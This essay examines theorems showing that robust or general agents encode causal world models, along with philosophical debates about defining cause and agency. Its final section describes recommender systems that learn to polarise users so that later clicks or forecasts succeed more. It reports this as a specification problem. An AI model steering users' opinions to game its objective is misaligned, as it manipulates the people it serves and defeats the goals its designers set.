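A machine that must do well in many different circumstances can hold fewer untested false beliefs than two agents that always cooperate. It must know something about its surroundings, and several recent theorems address how much it must know and whether that knowledge has to be causal.

Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970) shows only that some optimal regulator responds to each state of the system in a fixed way. A regulator that did the same thing in every state could qualify, so the theorem does not prove that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it, though people often cite it as proof of this.

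### Coping with a changed environment

Richens and Everitt prove something stronger about agents that keep choosing well after their environment changes. They measure performance by *regret*, the expected utility that an agent loses by following its own policy instead of the best one:

regret = expected utility of the best policy − expected utility of the agent's policy

"Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models" (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent with low enough regret across a large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. If its regret is always zero, the model is exact.

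One of their examples is a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a painkiller to patients with two diseases that nobody can observe directly. Suppose the diseases are an infection and an inflammation, and the painkiller does 3 units of good to a patient with inflammation and 1 unit of harm to anyone else. It is then worth giving to a whole ward if more than a quarter of the patients have inflammation.

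Half the patients in the doctor's usual ward have the infection. Inflammation affects 80% of them and 40% of the others, or 60% of the ward, so the doctor prescribes the painkiller. These figures fit two causal models. Curing every infection would reduce inflammation to 40% if the infection causes inflammation, but would leave it at 60% if inflammation makes people prone to infection.

The doctor then moves to a ward where colleagues have cured only the infection in half the patients and both diseases in the rest. If the first model is right, 20% of these patients have inflammation and the doctor should withhold the painkiller. If the second is right, 30% have it and the doctor should prescribe the painkiller. A doctor who relies on the wrong model loses 0.2 units per patient, even though both models led to the right decision in the old ward.

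The proof runs this reasoning backwards. Suppose a researcher knows the doctor's utilities but not how the diseases are related, and presents the doctor with a series of wards. In each, a fraction q of the patients have had only their infection cured, and the rest have had both diseases cured. If p is the chance that inflammation remains after someone cures only the infection, a fraction pq of the ward has inflammation. An optimal doctor starts prescribing when pq reaches 1/4, so the researcher can calculate

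p = 1 / (4q)

A doctor who switches at q = 0.625 reveals that p is 0.4. The researcher then repeats the test with patients who were all given the infection. If the doctor now switches at q = 0.3125, p is 0.8. Inflammation is more common when someone imposes the infection than when someone removes it, so the infection causes inflammation.

In larger models, the proof starts with the variables that directly affect utility, then finds their causes, then the causes of those. Although the researcher sees only the agent's choices, the proof recovers everything upstream of the utility, including relations between variables that the agent never observes.

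### What the theorem assumes

The theorem depends on several conditions:

- The agent's decision doesn't affect the other variables that determine its utility. The painkiller relieves pain but cures neither disease.
- No single policy is best for every possible distribution of those variables.
- The model includes all common causes of its variables.
- The researcher knows the utility function.
- The agent copes with all *local interventions* and with random mixtures of them. A local intervention changes a variable without regard to the others, for example by fixing its value or reversing it.

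Even then, the theorem holds only for "almost all" environments. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as one where a variable affects another's variance but not its mean, and so doesn't affect expected utility.

Richens and Everitt assume that the agent knows which change has occurred. This strengthens their conclusion, because adapting to a change is easier when the agent knows what it is, and any knowledge required for the easier task is also required for the harder one.

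They also prove that when regret is small, errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it. The researcher may miss weak causal links but won't find any that don't exist. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to keep regret low.

To test the method, Richens and Everitt generated 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables. Even when they allowed the agent a regret of 30% of the difference in utility between its two options, the method identified the direction of causation in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing. But the agents were simulated decision rules. They calculated the best decision and had the agent choose at random whenever the worse one was within its regret limit. The experiment therefore tests how well the method extracts a model from a robust agent, not whether training produces such models.

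### Pursuing many goals in one environment

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. They assume that the environment is finite and fully observable, that its rules never change, and that every state can be reached from every other. Each goal is a sequence of subgoals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences. The *depth* of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

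If an agent does well enough on all goals up to some depth, one can provably work out from its policy how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. These probabilities form a *transition model*, which is enough to simulate the environment.

The icy floor from the mouse experiment illustrates the proof. Suppose a robot that tries to go right from the middle square succeeds with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips. We offer it two tasks that begin with different moves. In each task, the robot must try to go right ten times, returning to the middle after each attempt. It completes the first task if at most k attempts succeed, and the second if more than k succeed.

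The robot can't influence whether it slips, so it should simply choose the likelier result. More than 7 successes has a probability of 0.53, so at k = 7 it should choose the second task. More than 8 has a probability of only 0.24, so at k = 8 it should switch to the first. From the switch at 8 we estimate the probability of going right as (8 − ½)/10 = 0.75. The estimate happens to be exact here, but in general the error satisfies

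|estimate − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

P is the true probability and n is the goal depth. The agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Ten attempts make a goal of depth 21, because each attempt adds two subgoals and the first move adds one. For P = 0.75, the bound gives these maximum errors:

| Attempts | Goal depth | Agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best | Agent succeeds at least 10% as often as the best |
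|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.046 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.014 | 0.043 |

Even a fairly unsuccessful agent must therefore encode accurate probabilities if it can pursue deep enough goals. A robot that put the probability at 0.65 would bet that at most 700 of 1,000 attempts would succeed, and it would win that bet less than once in a thousand tries.

Rare events are an exception. If an action leads to some state with probability 0.001, the error bound for the 90% agent at depth 201 is 0.0033, more than three times that probability, so the agent might know almost nothing about the event.

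An agent that pursues only immediate goals needn't encode transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind reveals nothing about the size of any of them. It only needs to identify the action most likely to achieve the goal on the next step, and that action might succeed 90% of the time or 9%.

The experiments used random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents trained on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, and transition models were then recovered from their choices. For goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 with the least training to 0.034 with the most. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. However, these agents had learned explicit models and used them to plan, so the experiments show only that a model can be recovered from the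 choices of an agent already known to have one.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can't fully observe. The proof requires agents that randomise to succeed more than half as often as the best agent. This is because the robot in the example could toss a coin to choose between the two tasks and succeed half the time whatever the ice was like, and we could learn nothing about the ice from its choices.

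An agent needs less causal knowledge to pursue many goals than to cope with many environments. Richens and colleagues consider two variables that change together, one of which affects the other within the same time step. An agent can use a transition model to predict both without knowing which one affects the other. In the hospital, an agent could learn how each available treatment changes the rates of both diseases without learning whether the infection causes the inflammation. It would need to know this only if someone else intervened on one of them.

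### Decisions with consequences and unannounced changes

Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision does not affect the environment, which excludes the mouse, the sprinkler controller and most other examples of steering. They expected that this restriction could be removed, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) removed it in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. Their proof covers agents whose actions affect later variables, such as a factory robot that moves around and transforms products. They also identify conditions under which one robust agent is enough to recover the full causal model and work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

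All these results treat the agent as a function that receives a goal or a description of the change. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) consider agents that have to discover the change for themselves. They prove that if two environments require different actions at the same point, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must reach that point with different memories in each.

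They tested this in a simulated corridor that ends in a fork. The agent's goal is to reach either the upper or the lower end, but in some episodes the "up" and "down" controls are swapped and nobody tells the agent. It can find out only by trying one of them.

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory | 19% |
| Sees its last few positions and actions | 88% |
| Recurrent network that remembers positions | 75% |
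| Recurrent network that remembers positions and actions | 78% |
| No memory, but someone tells it whether the controls are swapped | 100% |

An agent that always picked the same control at the fork would succeed half the time. The agent without memory did worse because it often dithered there until time ran out. Yamin and colleagues also tried to predict from each agent's internal state whether the controls were swapped. When the agents first reached the fork, these predictions were no better than chance. After the agents with memory tried one arm and came back, accuracy rose to at least 97%, while for the agent without memory it stayed at 50%.

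This is good evidence that such agents must remember which environment they are in, but here that takes only one bit. A second theorem by Yamin and colleagues gives conditions under which one can recover transition probabilities from memory. It assumes the memory is sufficient to predict how well each action would serve a rich set of test goals. The values of those goals are averages over the transition probabilities, so a memory that meets this assumption already contains much of the model.

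### Does the premise already contain the conclusion?

The changes in the 2024 theorem are interventions by definition, so it may seem unsurprising that an agent must know their effects to choose well after every one of them.

Richens and Everitt reply that the result is less obvious than it looks. The doctor only answers "prescribe" or "withhold", yet those answers are enough to work out how two unobserved diseases affect each other. Richens and Everitt also assume nothing about how the agent makes its choices, so the theorem would still apply if the agent used any shortcut that deep learning might discover.

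I would add nothing to the logic of that reply, but it leaves a weaker form of the objection standing.

The theorem gives someone who rejects causal vocabulary no reason to adopt it, because the theorem uses that vocabulary to specify which changes the agent must handle. Such a person could require robustness only to other changes, such as a biased selection of patients, which Richens and Everitt agree do not naturally count as interventions.

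Richens and colleagues warn of a similar circularity in research on the internal workings of neural networks. Researchers sometimes alter a network's representation of the world and check that its behaviour changes to match. Given the 2024 theorem, assuming that an agent will respond well to such interventions is close to assuming that it has a causal model.

### Prediction indexed by an input

Someone who wants to avoid appealing to interventions could treat each change as a label. The agent would receive "ward 7" instead of "the ward where colleagues cured the infection", and learn what to expect there. Richens and Everitt themselves note that one can calculate the effect of an intervention by adding a variable that records it and conditioning on that variable.

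Labels work well as long as the agent has experience of every ward. To choose well in a ward it has never seen, it needs some connection between the labels. In the hospital example, the connection is that curing the infection does not change the process that produces inflammation. One can state this in terms of probabilities in different wards, much as Dawid does with regimes, but it is the same modularity assumption that the causal model makes.

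The 2025 theorem is easier to restate without the concept of cause. A transition model gives the probability of each next state for each current state and action. Richens and colleagues call it a predictive model, while Yamin and colleagues define the same kind of model with the do-operator. The choice of notation does not affect these probabilities when the agent observes the full state, because nothing hidden can then confound the relationship between its action and the next state.

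A transition model still has to correctly predict the effects of actions that the agent would not normally take in a given state, since a new goal may call for them. It therefore contains more than a summary of past behaviour. But the only interventions it needs to cover are the agent's own actions, so it can contain much less than a graph of how all the variables affect each other.

A machine also does not necessarily benefit from having a causal graph built in. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compares models with and without such a graph. When the models could observe everything, the model without a graph predicted equally well in unfamiliar conditions. The correct graph helped when part of the environment was hidden or its layout changed.

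### The lookup table

A machine could, in principle, store the right action for every situation and look it up. The doctor's table might have a row for each value of q, with "withhold" in every row up to 0.62 and "prescribe" from 0.63 onward, and contain nothing about what the infection causes.

The theorems apply to this table as much as to any other policy. A researcher could find the row where the answer changes and calculate that about 40% of patients still have inflammation after someone cures their infection. When Richens and Everitt say that an agent has learned a causal model, they mean that its policy is *informationally equivalent* to one. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. So the lookup table isn't a counterexample, but it shows that an agent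 can "contain a model" in this sense without using one to plan.

Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) offer a practical reply in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*. They argue that a table would be impossibly large in any complex environment and could only interpolate between stored cases when given a new input or goal.

A rough count supports their argument about size. With ten yes-or-no variables, an experimenter can leave each one alone, fix it at yes, fix it at no or reverse it. That gives 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations, not counting mixtures. If each variable has at most two direct causes, a causal model of the same system needs at most 40 probabilities. A machine with limited memory that handles all million combinations very likely stores something closer to those 40 probabilities than to a table with an entry for every combination.

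Adlam and colleagues also argue that any function which reliably picks the best action must contain predictions of what each action would achieve. That seems too strong, since the short-sighted agents of the 2025 theorem choose perfectly without encoding the probabilities. Adlam and colleagues concede that the difference between looking up and modelling is one of degree, because a system that models its environment also relies on similarities to past cases.

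Training only on records of the doctor's usual ward, however many there are, couldn't fill in even a table correctly, because those records are compatible with both causal models. Richens and Everitt conclude more generally that an agent can't become robust if its training data and built-in assumptions leave the causal structure undetermined. This holds whether or not the finished machine represents anything, and it may be the theorem's most useful consequence for people who build such machines.

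### Narrow agents and agents that relearn

We can conclude little about simple machines from either theorem. A thermostat or a sprinkler controller has one goal and copes with few changes to its surroundings. A Go policy that no longer learns may be extremely good at Go, but it pursues one goal under rules that never change. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to a smaller set of changes have some causal knowledge, though less than a full model.

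Agents that relearn in each environment are another exception. The 2024 proof uses only the policy that an agent ends up with in each environment, however the agent learned it. Suppose a doctor relearned by trial and error in every new ward. A researcher could recover the whole causal model from the resulting policies, although the doctor would never know more than what works in the current ward. Richens and Everitt therefore limit their claim about what agents must have learned to agents that adapt without retraining.

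A system can meet the definition of agents by adaptation without having the causal model that the theorem requires. Kenton and colleagues' mouse adapts only after a long run of trials on the altered ice, and it can count as an agent by adapting to just a few changes. The theorem applies only to systems that choose well immediately after every local intervention.

The same point helps answer the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who held that the world is its own best model and that intelligent machines could do without internal ones. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents. This is true of a machine that must succeed at long tasks on the first attempt, but one that can fail and try again may store less information internally and get more of it from the world, as Brooks proposed.

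### What an observer's definition has to mention

Even if every highly capable agent contains a causal model, an observer's definition of agency need not mention cause. Similarly, every competent translator knows some grammar, but we can define competence by the quality of the translations.

Richens and colleagues similarly describe an agent as a function from histories and goals to actions, require a minimum rate of success, and then derive the world model. They regard this as an advantage over theories that assume a world model from the start, because one can measure competence. Their standard still makes some causal assumptions, since it compares the agent's success with what the best possible policy would have achieved. But those assumptions concern the observer's test, and the observer would need them even if the agent contained no model.

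The theorems do give the observer a practical reason to think causally about very capable agents. If a machine chooses well after any local intervention, its choices will follow the causal structure of its surroundings. An observer who knows that structure and the machine's goal can predict what it will do after a change nobody has tried. With only records of its past behaviour, the observer may predict the wrong choice, as the doctor might in the new ward.

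## Whether cause can be defined without agents or an observer's choices

Thinking causally helps an observer predict what a capable machine will do after an unfamiliar change. The definitions of agency that avoid the word "cause" still need some account of what would happen if somebody interfered. Both points favour defining agents in terms of cause, provided that we can define cause without relying on the idea of an agent. Some philosophers think we can't, and at least one thought that causes don't exist.

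### Russell's case against causes

Bertrand Russell (1913), in *On the Notion of Cause, with Applications to the Free-Will Problem*, called the law of causality "a relic of a bygone age". He observed that the word "cause" never occurs in advanced sciences such as gravitational astronomy, and argued that physics had stopped looking for causes because there are none.

Russell mainly attacks the principle "same cause, same effect". He takes it to mean that for every event there is another that always follows it after a certain time. If you put a penny in a ticket machine, a ticket normally follows, but an earthquake might wreck the machine first. To guarantee the ticket, the cause would have to include everything nearby that could interfere, and the more it includes, the less likely the same cause is to occur again. The principle works only for events that we describe vaguely, such as "a stone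 hits a window", and Russell thought that sciences advance by getting rid of such descriptions. For example, they replace "bodies fall" with an account of how fast bodies fall, which depends on their shape, the air, the latitude, the altitude and, in theory, the positions of the sun and moon.

Russell also denied that a cause determines its effect in a way that the effect doesn't determine the cause. Many different things can cause a death, which makes it hard to infer the cause from the effect, but he argued that this is only because "a death" is a vague description. If the cause is drinking a dose of arsenic and the effect is the state of the whole world five minutes later, one cause can have many effects. He attributed our sense that causes compel their effects to an analogy with the human will. Compulsion involves a thwarted desire, and inanimate objects such as windows have no desires.

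The argument about earthquakes is a weak objection to the interventionist idea of cause, which requires only that turning the sprinkler on or off would change whether the grass is wet within some normal range of conditions. A burst pipe falls outside that range, so it isn't a counterexample. The argument about direction is harder to answer. If the laws of physics let us calculate earlier states from later ones as well as later from earlier, we can't tell from those laws which states are the causes. Willems made a similar complaint about the gas law.

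According to PhilPapers' *causal eliminativism*, Russell later became more tolerant of causal terms in science, and the view now known as neo-Russellianism is milder than his original one. Neo-Russellianism holds that causation is a higher-level phenomenon absent from fundamental physics. Higher-level causation would be enough for a causal definition of agents, since we don't expect to find agents in fundamental physics either.

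### Effective strategies

Cartwright (1979), in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, agrees with Russell that we can't derive causal laws from laws of association, which describe only how often things occur together. But she rejects his view that we can do without causal laws.

Cartwright's argument starts from a letter she received from a company that insures college teachers. The company admitted that buying its life insurance wouldn't make her live longer, but added that its policyholders live longer, on average, than those of companies that serve the general public. In *How To Do Things With Causes* (Cartwright, 2009), she returned to the letter and pointed to the longevity of college professors. In her other example, the builders of the Panama Canal found that, whatever they believed or wanted, spraying oil on swamps stopped the spread of malaria and burying contaminated blankets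 did not.

There are facts about which strategies work, but correlations aren't enough to identify them. People who hold an insurance policy do live longer, but buying a policy doesn't prolong life, whereas giving up smoking does. Cartwright concludes that this difference must lie in causal laws.

One might hope that better statistics would do instead. Cartwright's reply uses an example in which smoking causes heart disease but smokers also tend to exercise. We can put numbers on it. Suppose that 90% of smokers exercise and only 20% of non-smokers do, and that the rates of heart disease are as follows:

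| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| People who exercise | 10% | 5% |
| People who don't | 40% | 30% |
| Everyone | 13% | 25% |

Smoking is harmful in both groups, yet smokers as a whole have about half as much heart disease. Dividing the population by exercise reveals the harm, but dividing it by some other variable might hide the harm again. We need to know which divisions to trust, and Cartwright's answer is that we should compare people who are alike in every other cause of heart disease:

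C causes E if and only if P(E | C, K) > P(E | K) for every K

Each K is one combination of the other factors that cause or prevent E, leaving out any that C produces. If smoking harmed the heart by raising blood pressure, for instance, comparing only people with the same blood pressure would hide the harm.

Cartwright acknowledges that her condition mentions causes on both sides, so it doesn't define cause in other terms, but it does restrict which causal laws can go with a given set of statistics. Sometimes only one set of laws fits, but more often several do, so two worlds could share all their correlations and differ in what causes what, like the doctor's two models of the hospital ward. Cartwright argues that we can't eliminate causal laws from a scientific approach to changing the world, because any definition of an effective strategy has to include this condition.

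This is a problem for Russell's substitute for the concept of cause. He suggested that when one event has preceded another many times, without exception, we may call the earlier event the cause. By that standard, the sprinkler with the disconnected hose would count as a cause of brown grass.

It is less clear that Cartwright has shown that causes would exist if nobody had any strategies. In *Two Bits of Noûs From 1979*, Ismael and Price compare her paper with one by the philosopher John Perry from the same journal in the same year. Perry described following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had to think "*I* am making a mess" before he would stop and fix the bag, but the word "I" doesn't name an extra thing in the universe. Causal laws might likewise be indispensable to anyone who acts, even if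 a complete description of the universe could leave them out.

### Cause as what an agent could use

Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed a theory of this kind in 1993. They compared causation to colour (Evans, Milburn and Shrapnel 2021, *Causal asymmetry from the perspective of a causal agent*). Whether something is red depends on how it looks to creatures with eyes like ours. Similarly, A causes B if bringing about A would be a way for an agent to bring about B. Menzies and Price could agree with Russell that we get the idea of cause from our own will, without concluding that we should give up the idea.

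A stronger view treats the ability to observe and act as more basic than physics. On this view, "if someone strikes the match, it will light" gets its meaning from how an agent could prove it false, by striking the match and seeing nothing happen. But people also make causal claims about things that nobody can do. *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI* (Cohen, 2022) takes an example from Pearl, who asks what would happen to the tides if we removed the moon. A defender could say that the moon attracts water just as smaller bodies within our reach do, but "just as" here seems to mean "by the same causal process".

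Circularity is a bigger worry for anyone who wants to define agents. Kenton and colleagues' definition refers to the effects of a system's actions. If an effect is whatever an agent can bring about, then the definition relies on the concept it is meant to explain. Russell rejected a dictionary's definition of cause for the same kind of fault, because it described one process as taking place "in consequence of" another, which already assumes the idea of cause.

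### Interventions without agents

James Woodward objects that the agency theory makes causation too subjective and too human, and he defines an intervention without mentioning agents. In Evans and colleagues' summary, an intervention must take total control of the supposed cause and remove any correlation between cause and effect that doesn't come from the intervention.

Suppose a rotten branch falls on the sprinkler and jams the valve shut. If the branch doesn't damage the lawn and was equally likely to fall in any weather, its fall is as good an intervention on the valve as an experimenter's would be. If a storm brought the branch down and also soaked the lawn, the fall doesn't count as an intervention, because the rain would make the grass green. A gardener shutting the valve whenever rain is forecast doesn't count either, even though the gardener is an agent.

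Woodward's conditions still use causal language, since the branch has to jam the valve and mustn't affect the lawn in any other way. This circularity is no worse than that in Cartwright's condition. To find out whether the valve affects the grass, we have to know what the branch does, but we can know that without knowing whether the valve affects the grass. More importantly for a definition of agency, the circular definition doesn't refer to agents. One can therefore take cause as understood and define agents in terms of it, much as geometry defines a triangle in terms of points and lines without first defining those.

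Price argued in 2007 that intervention is a "Trojan Horse" for people who want causes to be objective. When we imagine someone shutting the valve today, we keep yesterday's grass as it was and let tomorrow's change. Price thinks we do this because we know about the past but not the future, and so treat the future as open to us. The direction from cause to effect would then come from our position in time. Evans and colleagues accept that if two regions of the universe had opposite thermodynamic directions, agents in different regions might disagree about which events were causes.

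The two sides are fairly close, as Price himself concluded in 2017. Woodward says that causal relations are objective once someone has fixed the variables and the level of detail, and Price says that creatures who share our position in time will agree about causes. The remaining disagreement hardly matters for identifying agents, because any machine we could build and test would share our direction in time.

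### A machine with a causal viewpoint

In *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism*, Milburn and Shrapnel (2020) try to show what an agent's viewpoint consists of physically. They describe a machine with sensors, actuators (parts that act on the world), a memory and a mechanism for learning. It also needs a supply of usable energy to keep it out of equilibrium with its surroundings.

In the simplest example, the machine shoots particles towards a hill. At first, it shoots half with low energy and half with high energy. Low-energy particles roll back, and high-energy ones go over the top and never return. The machine records the energy it used each time and whether the particle came back, and it gets a reward for each return. It soon learns that low energy brings particles back and starts using it almost every time.

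An outside observer who can't read the machine's records of its actions and sensations sees only a source emitting particles less randomly than before and an absorber beyond the hill heating up more slowly. Thermodynamics can describe both changes without the concept of cause. Milburn and Shrapnel therefore locate causal relations inside the machine, in how its record of actions relates to its record of sensations.

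This lets them answer Russell's argument about direction. They agree that cause has no place in the physics of a closed system, but the only truly closed system may be the whole universe. Anything that acts or learns is open to its surroundings, and for open systems the two directions differ. An actuator does work on the world and loses free energy (energy available for work), while the world does work on a sensor, which gains it. If time ran backwards, actuators and sensors would swap roles.

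In the talk *Quantum and classical causal agents*, Shrapnel (2021) distinguishes two objections to agency theories of causation: that they imply there would be no causes without humans, and that they imply causes would have been different if humans had been different. Using a machine as the agent partly answers the first objection. Evans and colleagues conclude that there can be causation without humans, but not without agents.

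Milburn and Shrapnel largely accept the second complaint, since what a machine counts as a cause depends on its parts. A machine that can only emit and detect light will miss everything else. They also describe a machine with two actuators that faces a device like the staircase light. There are sixteen possible rules for how two switches could control one light. The machine can find the right one by trying all four combinations of switch positions, but a machine that could reach only one switch couldn't try them all.

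Machines with the same sensors, actuators and way of learning should arrive at the same model, apart from small errors, and Evans and colleagues regard this agreement as a form of objectivity. But agreement doesn't make a model correct. If a thousand copies of the sprinkler with the disconnected hose each had a camera and a program that looks for correlations between the valve and the colour of the grass, they would all wrongly learn that opening the valve turns the grass brown. The particle machine avoids this mistake because it starts by choosing energies at random, so nothing influences both its choice and the particle's return. Its model is right because its actions meet Woodward's conditions, whether or not another machine arrives at the same one.

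### Is the circle harmful?

The charge of circularity depends on using "agent" in two different senses. Cohen's theory derives what counts as an intervention from an agent's actions, but his agent is only a function that takes an observation and a memory and returns an action and a new memory. Milburn and Shrapnel describe theirs by its parts and its energy supply. Neither description requires the agent to pursue a goal, although the particle machine happens to get a reward.

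Kenton and colleagues want to define systems that steer toward goals. If explaining cause requires only something that can interfere with the world, a random-number generator wired to a motor would be enough, as long as somebody recorded the results. We can then use cause to define these systems. The definition would be circular only if whatever interferes must already have goals of its own, and it is hard to see why it must, since a falling branch can interfere without having any.

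People probably learn the concepts of cause and agency together. A baby who kicks and sees a toy move learns about both the toy and its own powers. But many concepts are linked this way without either being suspect. Nobody could understand buying without understanding selling, yet whether someone sold a house is a matter of fact. The link is a problem for a philosopher who wants to explain cause and agency to someone who has neither concept, but not for an experimenter who already knows how to move a mouse's cheese and wants to know whether the mouse will adapt.

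### Four choices

Even if cause can be defined without agents, the definition may still depend on an observer. Abel and colleagues take four conditions for agency largely from a 2009 paper by Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that applying any of them requires making a choice first.

| Condition | What someone has to choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The system has a boundary | Which parts belong to it | A person's stick can be part of the person or part of the surroundings |
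| It is the source of its actions | Which variables to use in tracing an action to its source | A bird flaps its own wings, but a wrecking ball knocks over a wall |
| It has a goal | Which goals are meaningful | A broken thermostat stuck at 20° could "want" 20° |
| It adapts | Which changes in behaviour count | A fixed rule can give different outputs for different inputs |

The stick example comes from the physicist Niels Bohr. Choosing goals is difficult because any behaviour fits some goal, as with the rock whose utility was always 5. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour therefore add a principle, such as a preference for simple goals, but they can't determine from the behaviour which principle to add.

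Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but their examples show only that more than one frame is plausible. They leave open whether some frames are better than others, and Abel and colleagues suggest that frames might be chosen by how well they predict or explain. The comparison with frames of reference in physics is also incomplete so far. A physicist who knows a train's speed relative to the track can calculate its speed relative to a passing car. Nobody has a similar rule for converting a judgement about agency from one frame to another, and Abel and colleagues leave a mathematical definition of frames to future work.

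### Leaving out a variable

Kenton and colleagues use an example to show how much the choice of variables matters. A designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, the blueprint determines what thermometer gets built, and the thermometer determines whether the readings are correct. Three modellers apply the discovery algorithms to this case, and two of them leave something out.

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
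|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correct reading | Blueprint | Correct reading |
| Thermometer, correct reading | Thermometer | Correct reading |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

The thermometer is a chance variable in the first model, a decision in the second and a utility in the third. Suppose people started to measure temperature on a different scale. In the first model, the designer would respond by drawing a different blueprint, so the blueprint is the decision. The second model has no blueprint and represents only that the factory would produce a different thermometer, so the thermometer is the decision.

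The models don't contradict each other, because the thermometer's mechanism means something different in each. In the first it is the rule by which builders turn a blueprint into a thermometer, and in the second it is how often they produce each kind of thermometer. Each classification also makes sense in ordinary language, since somebody decided what thermometer to make and the designer wanted the blueprint to result in a particular thermometer. In general, if a modeller leaves out a utility, the algorithm labels the variables that directly affect it as utilities, and if the modeller leaves out a decision, the algorithm labels the variables it directly affects as decisions.

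The number of agents can also depend on how detailed the model is. In one kind of reinforcement learning, an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" predicts how much reward they will bring. A detailed model of this system contains two agents, because the actor is trained to choose actions the critic rates highly and the critic is trained to predict accurately. A model with fewer variables contains only one. Kenton and colleagues consider both models accurate, but warn that the level of detail may affect whether the method finds any agents at all.

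### Measuring and setting

Everitt accepts that the variables form a frame, but argues that causal relations are objective within it. Each variable needs a procedure for measuring it and a procedure for setting it. Once people have agreed on those, the results will follow the same distribution whoever does the experiment. In his view, the dependence on variables isn't a special weakness of causal language, because people who use ordinary words also have to make sure that they are talking about the same thing.

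This position is the same as Woodward's, but it usefully adds that the frame must include ways to set the variables. Suppose two gardeners measure the colour of a lawn with the same camera and want to know whether green grass attracts rabbits. One makes the grass green with water and the other with paint. They may well get different answers even though both measured correctly, because they set the variable in different ways and so are studying two different variables.

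Everitt's reply leaves open which procedures to choose, and Cohen complains that existing causal frameworks give no guidance on this. His own theory suggests some tests. The order of two actions shouldn't matter if they set separate variables that work independently, and if they set the same variable, only the later one should count. Cohen also requires the model to match the world, so that acting and then measuring the result gives the same answer as measuring first and then working out the action's effect in the model. A badly chosen set of variables can fail these tests, so the choice isn't entirely up to the observer.

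Cohen's main example, a robot that arranges and pushes dominoes, shows that causal relations can change without any change of observer. If the robot pushes a row from the left, each domino knocks over the one to its right. If it pushes from the right, all the causal arrows reverse. The physical situation has changed, while the variables and the observer have stayed the same.

### Frames without causes

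The rival vocabularies also need a frame, so frame-dependence is not a reason to prefer them to cause. Someone who describes a system by its inputs and outputs has to decide where the system ends. Even Willems, who derived inputs from a system's laws, first had to choose which variables the laws were about.

Measures of influence depend on how finely they distinguish outcomes. The robot that had 2.32 bits of empowerment in an open space would have only 1 bit if its sensors showed just whether it had moved. Both figures are correct because they measure influence over different things.

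Predictability requires an observer by definition, and it also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Abel and colleagues mention that one can draw a learning program's boundary to include or exclude the random-number generator. Under a definition that requires some unpredictability, such as that of Hafez and colleagues, this choice could determine whether the program is an agent.

So all these definitions need a boundary and a set of variables. Causal definitions also need ways to set the variables, but an experimenter can check whether a way of setting a variable is a good one. Someone who tried to turn off the sprinkler by covering the lawn with a tarpaulin would find that the tarpaulin kept off the rain as well. Some of the choices that a predictive definition requires can't be checked in a similar way. Two observers who use the test of Orseau and colleagues may measure the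 length of descriptions differently, and if their descriptions predict the same behaviour, no experiment on the machine will show which observer is right.

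## What each vocabulary changes in the specification of a machine

Suppose a company wants its recommender to offer users what they want, but not to make users easier to predict by changing their opinions. The company has some reason to worry. *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) reports an experiment in which a system's recommendations changed how much people liked particular songs, especially when they trusted the system. Kaddour and colleagues describe a simulation in which a recommender learned to polarise users with its early recommendations, because later ones catering to the polarised views then succeeded more consistently.

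The company could write its requirement in any of the four vocabularies.

| Vocabulary | The requirement | How to test compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Earn clicks, but not by way of changed opinions | In a simulation, stop opinions from responding to posts, retrain everything and see whether new users get different posts |
| Input and output | Show at most one provocative post in five | Read the logs |
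| Influence | Keep opinions close to where they would have gone without the recommender | Give some users, chosen at random, a default feed and compare |
| Prediction | Forecast clicks as accurately as possible | Compare the forecasts with the clicks |

Suppose a new user clicks on 60% of balanced posts and 50% of provocative ones. Reading one provocative post changes the user's opinions, and they then click on 90% of provocative posts. The recommender has to choose two posts of the same kind. Two balanced posts get 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 clicks on average and two provocative ones get 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4, so a recommender that only maximises clicks will polarise the user.

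### Forecasts, rules and limits

A machine that only forecasts clicks is probably harmless if something else chooses the posts. If it also chooses the posts, it can make its forecasts more accurate by polarising the user. A forecaster that always predicts a click averages 1.2 correct predictions out of two with balanced posts and 1.4 with provocative ones. The prediction-only objective therefore rewards the polarisation the company wanted to rule out, which would count as an improvement on the test in the table.

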